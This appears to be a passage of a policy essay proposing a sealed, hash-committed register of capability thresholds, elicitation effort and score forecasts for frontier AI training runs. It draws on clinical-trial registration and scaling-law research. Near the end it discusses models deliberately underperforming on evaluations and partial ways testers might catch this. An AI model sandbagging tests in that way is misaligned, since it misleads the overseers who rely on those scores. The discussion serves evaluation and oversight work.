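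The record has to cover elicitation because the effort testers put into it can change a score substantially. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted that by early 2026, AI agents would solve roughly 55% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and roughly 85% with a lot. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers can adapt, asks testers to try as hard as an attacker with full access to the model would, which could include training it further on harmful tasks. The record should set a minimum level of effort for testers.

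METR's draft also requires a safety case before each increase in scale. The company has to argue, from test results and forecasts, that the next model will not cross a threshold before the safeguards for that threshold are in place. A third party has to approve the argument.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who build it. Naming the assessors in advance also keeps the project from looking for more lenient ones after a bad result.

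### A sealed record for a secret program

Scientific registers are usually public. No classified AI program is publicly known to have registered its predictions, but one could seal the record and publish only a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one number in the file from 70 to 75 produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from its hash or write a second file with the same hash.

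On the day of the deposit, the project would add a long random number to the file, compute the hash, and send the full file to the board and the cleared members of Congress. The board would publish the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as the government's daily *Federal Register*. After the tests, the board would recompute the hash from its own copy. If the two hashes matched, nobody had altered the record since publication.

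The random number stops a foreign agency from guessing the threshold and the predicted score. Without it, an agency might know the standard form and lack only those two values. If both are whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 10,000 possible hashes, and the agency could compute them all in less than a second and see which one matched. The date a hash is published could also reveal that a large run is about to start. The board could hide this by publishing a hash every week, using a meaningless file when it has nothing to register.

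The project could deposit ten records with different predictions and later open only the one that came true, and its hash would still match. The board should therefore accept only one numbered record for each run and require the project to add amendments as new entries. *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of software that controls AI agents, did something similar on a small scale. It used hashes to confirm that nobody had altered its transcripts since the judging, and it left the earlier results unchanged when it later added another model.

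The public would still depend on cleared officials to report the comparison honestly. The board could at least announce whether the results matched the record and whether its summary omitted anything important for secrecy, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

### What registration changed in medicine

Most of the evidence on whether registration works comes from clinical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered before publication, and only two of them (8%) found such a benefit.

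Registration could cause such a drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome, a researcher who can choose among 20 unrelated outcomes will find at least one apparent benefit about 40% of the time. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the main one, so without registration almost half of the later trials might have reported a success.

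Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few explanations, such as a shift toward comparing drugs with effective rivals, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. But all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding in the 1990s, before the national register opened in 2000, so researchers must have registered them after work had begun.

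Registered trials can also succeed much more often than 8% of the time. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases be Improved?* covered 83 registered heart trials with published results. Of these, 55% of the industry-funded trials and 25% of the others met their main goal. Some only had to show that a treatment was no worse than the alternative, which is easier. Still, the comparison suggests the 8% partly reflects the kind of trial the institute funded.

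Even a compulsory register does little if nobody compares it with the results. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared the outcomes in each article with those specified beforehand in a protocol or register, accepting any change the article disclosed, and found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new.

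The 87% includes trials that left out only a secondary outcome. In 13 trials (19%), the article omitted a planned main outcome, which is more serious and still common.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *JAMA*'s editors suggested that errors in a register were more a matter for the people who ran it. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the documents. Comparing them had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. For one trial, the researchers found three different lists of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

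An AGI program should therefore have one official record and one named body with a duty to check it. That body also needs the power to stop a model from advancing until the project has explained every departure from the record, because *COMPare* could only write letters. The program would have so few large training runs that a small staff could check them all.

### How well builders can predict a model

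Developers usually know in advance how much compute a training run will use, but they can test the model's abilities only during and after training, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. To predict the model's scores, they typically train smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the larger model.

Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores can be predicted before training. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on predicting scores from smaller models' pretraining loss. They found a close fit to a simple linear trend only 39% of the time, and seemingly harmless changes in the experiment could alter the trend completely.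 These findings can both be true, because the predictable curves come from controlled conditions, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. A program trying to reach AGI would keep changing its methods, so its scores may be harder to predict.

Predictions also get worse as the gap between the small and large models grows. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts of how often a model would solve test problems were useful only if the largest of the small models had at least about a hundredth of the final model's compute. The error then leveled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate. If a model's true success rate on the utility test were 5%, that error could put the prediction anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%, so even with a good forecast the project could not know which side of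 the threshold to expect.

Newer methods make better predictions. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that its method beat a standard curve by 44% across 66 tasks, partly because it uses a model's results on individual pieces of text instead of one average.

*Meta Models* (2026) describes a rare case in which researchers froze a forecast for a large training run. On August 25, 2026, when the public run, called Marin, was less than 4% complete, they recorded predictions of its later losses. All 14 measurements that followed fell within the predicted 90% ranges. That is encouraging, but the ranges may have been too wide, since ranges of exactly the right width would contain all 14 results only about 23% of the time if the results were independent. The run crashed at about 15% complete, before anyone could test the prediction for the finished model. The researchers had also recorded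 the forecast in their own version-control system, not with an independent register.

A trend can also break without warning. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Over nine months, the loss would fall by almost 0.12 at the new rate, compared with about 0.017 on the old trend.

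Even a correct prediction of the loss would not show what the model could do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the sudden acceleration is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it.

Outsiders can seldom check predictions based on compute. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed models, including all the 2026 models in his sample. A government program could disclose training compute in its record, at least to the board.

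A safety rule may have to be dropped if it depends on predictions that nobody can make. Anthropic's rule used to include a safety buffer, a sixfold scale-up below each threshold. When it removed the buffer in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish it, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that it might need quantitative predictions later.

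If a hypothetical model scores 1% on the utility test, and six times the effective compute multiplies its odds of success by four, the larger model will score about 4%, just below the threshold. If the odds grow eightfold, it will score about 7.5%, above it. The project can't tell which will happen by testing one model, so it would have to test several models of different sizes with equal effort, and register a range if the results were consistent with both.

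### An invented registration

A hypothetical hacking test has 100 tasks. The model tries each task ten times, and its score is the percentage of the 1,000 attempts that succeed. Before training, the project deposits the following record.

| Entry | What the project registers | Excuse this rules out later |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70 | "We always meant 75" |
| Tests | 100 listed tasks, none dropped except for a technical fault | "Ten of the tasks were unrealistic" |
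| Elicitation | At least 400 hours of expert work with listed tools | "The testers tried too hard" |
| Prediction | 62, with a 90% range of 56 to 68 | "We expected about 74, so this is nothing new" |
| Response | Report to the board from 60; stop from 70, or if testers cannot rule out 70 | "70 was only a warning" |
| Judge | The board's head of testing | "Our own experts read the result differently" |

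The finished model scores 74. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since a model with a true success rate of 70% would score that high less than 1% of the time.

Under the record, work stops and the project has to write a safety case before it can continue. It also has to explain why its prediction was off by 12 points. If its forecasting errors followed a bell curve, a range of 56 to 68 would imply only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a score of 74 or more. The project evidently misunderstood how its model would develop, and the board should distrust its next forecast until someone finds out why. For example, a new training method might have improved hacking much more than other skills.

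The project can still raise legitimate objections. If it finds a password in the test files, the testers can repair the test and rerun every attempt. If it thinks a threshold of 70 is too strict, it can use the rules for changing thresholds to request a looser one for later runs.

A score of 45 would also need an explanation, because it is 11 points below the range. The project's staff might welcome it, but the testers should first check whether their tools had failed or the model had deliberately underperformed.

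### Where registration falls short

Nobody can register a test for a danger they haven't thought of. Pachocki expects further major capabilities as OpenAI's loss keeps falling, but doesn't know what they will be. "We may not be testing for them today," he writes, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. There is no complete remedy, but testers can look for unexpected abilities after running the registered tests. The law could let those findings stop a model, but never clear one that had failed a registered test.

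Researchers can still explore under a plan fixed in advance, despite the common objection that such plans discourage it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that they can label a surprise as exploratory and then confirm it with a registered follow-up. In an AGI program, the model should stay locked down during the follow-up, even though some alarms will turn out to be false.

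Abilities that a model gains after pre-training are easier to handle. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The project can account for such gains by making a new record before each stage of training and whenever it gives a finished model powerful new tools. The end of pre-training is a good time to update the predictions, because Anthropic's Kaplan writes that loss can then help forecast a model's strength. METR's draft policy also calls for new tests at least every six months to catch such improvements.

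The project should register scores on dangerous tasks as well as the loss, because developers can manipulate the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Its high loss on ordinary text would make it look weaker than it was.

A model might also deliberately underperform on tests. The Frontier Model Forum expects that developers may increasingly have to consider abilities that make tests unreliable. Testers can partly address this by comparing each result with the model's other scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes how to predict a model's score on one benchmark, with a range, from its scores on others. If a model's coding results implied a hacking score of about 65 and it scored 45, the testers should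 investigate. They could also train it further on the hacking tasks to see whether its score jumped. But a model that held back on every related test would pass the comparison, and no known method reliably detects this kind of underperformance.

A project could register a range as wide as 20 to 95 and almost never be wrong, so forecasts are usually judged on the width of their ranges as well as on how often the result falls inside. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 AI models this way, and no model's 90% ranges contained the right answer more than 79% of the time. A project that let its own AI write the forecasts might therefore get ranges that were too narrow.

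Statisticians can combine accuracy and width in one penalty. For a 90% range, it is

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result misses it.

The range of 20 to 95 receives a penalty of 75 whenever the result falls inside it. The range of 56 to 68 would average a penalty of about 15 if it were an honest forecast and errors followed a bell curve, but the result of 74 gives it a penalty of 12 + 20 × 6 = 132. Honest forecasts receive much lower penalties over many runs, but an AGI program may complete only a few large runs a year.

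A quicker way to deter overly wide forecasts is to make the project prepare for every threshold within its predicted range. If it predicted a score of 20 to 95, it would need the safeguards for a threshold at 70 before training began. This would tempt the project to set the top of its range too low, so the board could raise the top of the next forecast by the amount of any overshoot. If a model scored 74 against a predicted maximum of 68, the board would add 6 points, turning a new forecast of 58 to 66 into 58 to 72, and the project would have to prepare to cross the threshold at 70.
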